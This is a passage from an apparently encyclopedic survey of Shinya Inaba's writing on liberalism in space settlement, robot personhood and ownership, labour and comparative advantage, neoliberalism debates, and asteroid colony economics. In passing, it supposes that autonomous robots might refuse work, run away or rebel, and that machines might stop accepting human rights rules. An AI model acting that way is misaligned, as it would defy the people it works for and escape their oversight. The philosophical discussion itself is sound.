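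Ohba's next objection concerns private activity. Liberalism restrains governments but encourages individuals and companies, and many of them now have plans for space. The first to arrive could turn their own habits into customary rules that put latecomers at a disadvantage or even endanger the people who stay behind. Settlers might also develop an ethics that conflicts with the one on Earth.

The last objection is that liberalism may not apply forever. On a spacecraft, one person who makes a hole in the hull can kill everybody, so Ohba doubts that the same rights could apply there as on Earth. By the time anyone can travel between stars, AI that surpasses humans may have the leading role. If human ethics is a product of evolution, as some philosophers hold, ethics may be different in a completely new environment, and Ohba asks how far it makes sense to rely on liberalism.

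Inaba does not appear to have replied directly, but he had anticipated some of this criticism in his article. He says he assumes a liberal order because he is asking which futures people with present moral ideals could accept, and because he expects markets, the rule of law and liberal ideals to last. Ohba's points about nationalism and superhuman AI are reasons to doubt that expectation. They matter much less to the question of which futures are acceptable, because even a likely future without liberal rights may be one that liberals should try to prevent. Inaba also concedes that present society may not be fully liberal, and that forced labour could return at a remote outpost that inspectors cannot reach.

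Inaba's later writing changes this position a little. In a research note on ethics between generations, *世代間倫理の論じ方*, he restates the liberal limits of his 2016 book, in which he expected AI machines to lead the way into space. He then mentions a reservation from his 2019 book *銀河帝国は必要か?* (Do We Need a Galactic Empire?). If communication networks put society under tight control, people might have reason to escape to places too far away for instant two-way contact. This is a liberal reason, but it applies only if liberalism on Earth is already failing.

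The note doesn't address Ohba's point about superhuman AI. In the article, Inaba expects that artificial persons, if they keep developing, will probably overtake natural persons in both numbers and ability, and he leaves open whether a society of such varied "humans" could grow out of the liberal order he assumes. Under his own rule, natural persons would keep their rights however far the machines surpassed them, because they could still answer for their actions, but the rule would protect them only as long as the machines accepted it.

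## Work, capitalism and the economics of settling space

If artificial persons overtook natural persons in ability, it is hard to see what natural persons could still do for a living. People already ask a milder version of this question about ordinary software. Inaba (2019), in *AI時代の労働の哲学* (A Philosophy of Labour for the Age of AI), treats the fear that AI will take people's jobs as an "old yet new problem", one case of the general fear that technology takes jobs. According to the National Diet Library's summary, he re-examines the concept of labour, asks whether AI will have the same impact as earlier mechanisation, and considers what it may do to capitalism. The summary doesn't give his answer, and no text has turned up for this book or his other one on the subject, *AI時代の資本主義の哲学* (A Philosophy of Capitalism for the Age of AI).

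### Machines as property and as workers

Inaba's earlier article on space and robots suggests part of an answer. Inaba thinks the existing rules for tools can cover robots without minds, and the rules for pets and livestock can cover robots at an animal's level. On this view, most AI would be another round of mechanisation, like the power loom, which replaced weavers but belonged to the mill owner, who kept whatever it earned. A machine that was a person would be something new, because it would be a worker, and nobody may own a worker. This is an inference from an article that grew out of talks in 2013, and he may have thought differently by 2019.

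The article also explains why a capable robot is awkward to own. A company wants an autonomous robot to do a complicated job without supervision. But a robot that can decide how to do the job can also refuse it, and a discontented one might run away or rebel. Inaba concludes that the manufacturer's liability for such a robot must be limited, like parents' responsibility for a child.

He proposes letting owners recover their investment before they free a robot, which would turn the robot from capital into an employee partway through its working life. Suppose a robot costs 10 million yen and earns 2 million a year after running costs. It pays for itself in five years. After that, if the robot wants its freedom and is fit for it, an owner who still needs its help must offer it a contract. But a buyer who gets back only the purchase price would have done better to put the money in a bank. If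 the owner may also take a profit, someone has to decide how much, and the robot has to work unpaid for longer to earn it.

Inaba doesn't expect owners' goodwill to sustain this arrangement. He thinks robots would have to demand their rights, and that even then some people would treat them worse than people have treated slaves, servants and children.

### What people could still sell

Inaba's main hope for natural persons is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an artificial person can draft 100 contracts or make 10 nursing visits in a day, while a natural person can draft one contract or make one visit. To make a visit, the artificial person gives up ten contracts, but the natural person gives up only one. If the natural person makes a visit in exchange for five contracts, both come out ahead.

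Inaba accepts that comparative advantage would still apply if natural persons became worse than artificial ones at every task. He ends the article by asking what the natural persons' comparative advantage would be. One candidate is building and maintaining computers, since he earlier imagines software persons who depend on others for this work. But he gives the work to physical robots as well as flesh-and-blood people, so people would have competitors there too.

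The principle also doesn't guarantee a living wage, because a gain from trade can be too small to live on. In the example, nobody will pay a natural person more for a visit than it costs to hire the artificial person for a tenth of a day. If manufacturers can keep adding machines cheaply, that cost could fall until a natural person can't earn enough from a day of visits to buy a day's food. People would then need some income besides wages. The software "Copies" in Egan's *Permutation City* already live on old investments, and natural persons who had investments might do the same among faster minds.

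No one can test these ideas about artificial persons with current figures on jobs and wages, because today's machines are all property. If robots earned wages, statisticians would presumably count those wages as labour income, and labour's share of national income could rise without any natural person being better off.

### Blaming neoliberalism

Long before AI was blamed for lost or insecure jobs, many people blamed neoliberalism. In Conversation 12, Inaba and the critics Yuta Araki and Toshihiro Yano discuss why "we" blame neoliberalism for anything and everything. The Japanese verb ending (*-te shimau*) suggests a habit that the speaker regrets or can't help, and the "we" includes the people talking.

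The complaint in the title is easy to understand, because "neoliberalism" has no agreed definition. Suppose a company stops hiring graduates because software can draft its documents, and a critic blames neoliberalism. The critic might mean weak employment law, pressure from shareholders, or a culture in which unemployed people are expected to blame themselves. A new law might help with the first but would do little about the last, so two people can both blame neoliberalism and disagree completely about what to change. If critics also use neoliberalism to explain loneliness and bad television, it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence against the explanation.

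People can make this complaint for different reasons. The journalist Nishikawa (2022) makes a pro-market version in *The Negative Aspects of Labelling Neoliberalism*. He calls Japan "extremely allergic" to the word "neoliberalism" and says that people have used it as a reason to reject reform and competition. A socialist could also object that the word distracts from capitalism itself.

Shintaro Kono, Inaba's partner in conversation 09, finds the word useful in his own books. His *戦う姫、働く少女* (Fighting Princesses, Working Girls, 2017) grew out of his Twitter comments on Disney's *Frozen*. Viewers had praised the film's song "Let It Go" as an expression of feminist feeling. Kono argues that under neoliberalism since the 1980s, a new kind of capitalism has absorbed feminism's story of liberation. In a 2022 book on masculinity, *新しい声を聞くぼくたち* (roughly, We Who Hear New Voices), he argues that men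 who give up "toxic" masculinity also tend to be winners in the new economy because they have the flexibility it rewards. He warns that simply praising them may deepen the resentment of men who are losing out.

These arguments are more specific than the habit criticized in the title, because Kono says who gains and how. But he also nearly equates neoliberalism with postfeminism and with post-Fordism, the flexible production that followed the era of the assembly line. That makes it harder to tell which of the three is causing the harm. He evidently wants to keep the term "neoliberalism", though he might agree that others overuse it.

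No text has turned up for conversation 12 or for four others: 01, on society in the new century, with Takehiro Ohya; 09, on pop culture, capitalism and labour, with Kono; 10, on looking beyond the "neoliberalism" debate, with Ryoji Kaneko; and 11, on China, Haruki Murakami and the manga *Attack on Titan*, with Kai Kajitani. What the speakers said about the economic future is therefore unknown, including whether Kaneko, Araki and Yano share the complaint about neoliberalism and whether Kajitani discussed China's economy or technology. None of the five titles mentions AI. Takeshita found references to AI in several parts of the book but didn't say which of these conversations contained any.

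### Why leave Earth?

Inaba's economic argument about space survives in much more detail, in the same article as his discussion of robots. In the 1970s the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building huge artificial habitats in orbit because he assumed humanity would soon outgrow the Earth. Inaba thinks that assumption has turned out to be wrong. Population growth has slowed sharply, and he expects the population to level off this century or next unless people start living dramatically longer. Better mining and more efficient use have also made shortages of raw materials less likely in the near future. On raw materials he cites the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg, whose optimism about the environment many scientists dispute, so the population argument is the stronger of the two.

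Space might still attract people by making them rich, since asteroids contain metals, water and hydrocarbons. For most of history, new land led to larger populations because families with more food raised more children. Inaba, following the economist Oded Galor, argues that this is no longer true. In modern economies, people have fewer children and spend more on each one's education, which raises productivity and leads to further inventions. Wealth from asteroids would therefore mainly raise living standards, and most of the people enjoying it could stay on Earth.

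The argument works only for natural persons. Elsewhere in the article, Inaba expects artificial persons to eventually outnumber natural ones. A factory could keep adding robots long after human families had settled at two children. If those robots needed a great deal of metal and energy, pressure to expand into space could return, a connection Inaba doesn't make.

Without population pressure, settlement depends on how many people want it enough to pay for it. Building a colony is expensive, and settlers would give up nearly every convenience of life near Earth, including live conversation with people there. A signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, so people there could still talk to Earth fairly normally. From the asteroid belt it takes roughly a quarter to half an hour, so settlers would have to send messages and wait for replies. Inaba expects such places to attract mainly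 people who want to be left alone. A mining or research base might also become a colony by accident, as its staff stayed longer and had children.

A distant colony could import knowledge by radio but would have to supply most of its own energy, minerals, food and labour, because hauling goods out of Earth's gravity is expensive. This is a serious problem for O'Neill's free-standing station, which might grow its own food but has no ore, and could survive only by importing materials and exporting valuable finished goods. Inaba therefore prefers an asteroid with living quarters dug into it. The residents can mine the rest, and the rock protects them from radiation. They would still have to trade, since an asteroid rich in metal may have little water. Colonies on planets and large moons have ore too, but lifting exports into space is difficult there, as it is on Earth.

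Inaba guesses that even a good asteroid would support a mining colony for only a few decades to a few hundred years, after which the residents would need another industry or another asteroid. They could also start by towing their asteroid to the Earth–Moon system, which would be enormously expensive but would make transport cheap and communication quick. He says space there is limited because the system has only five Lagrange points, where an object can keep its position relative to the Earth and the Moon. That probably overstates the shortage, since several colonies could orbit near the same point.

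Inaba sketches several outcomes. Most people may stay on Earth while a much larger space workforce runs bases owned by companies, governments or international bodies. If some bases near the Moon grew into cities of tens of thousands, they might claim self-government, and lawyers would have to work out how a new state could form off Earth. Colonies farther away could become so independent that their people eventually diverged from the rest of humanity. To prevent this, settlers would have to recreate Earth's environment wherever they went, and he doubts this would be worth the expense. He provisionally concludes that humans who want to remain biologically much as they are should keep to exploration and mining, and give up on permanent homes in space.

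This conclusion is about what makes economic sense for most people, and it allows exceptions. Inaba sets aside any sudden catastrophe that forces people to flee the Earth, but he allows that some might settle elsewhere in advance as insurance. Private ventures like those that worried Ohba might also go ahead at a loss if their backers cared enough.

Inaba points out that changing the workers has costs too, though it might seem cheaper than building them an Earthlike home. People rebuilt for space may fit badly into ordinary society and would need compensation, and robots with minds would need some reward for going. Both costs would fall in a society where many kinds of "human" already lived together, because more of its members would volunteer. He refuses to recommend creating such a society for the sake of space development, because he thinks that would get things backwards and conflict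 with liberalism.
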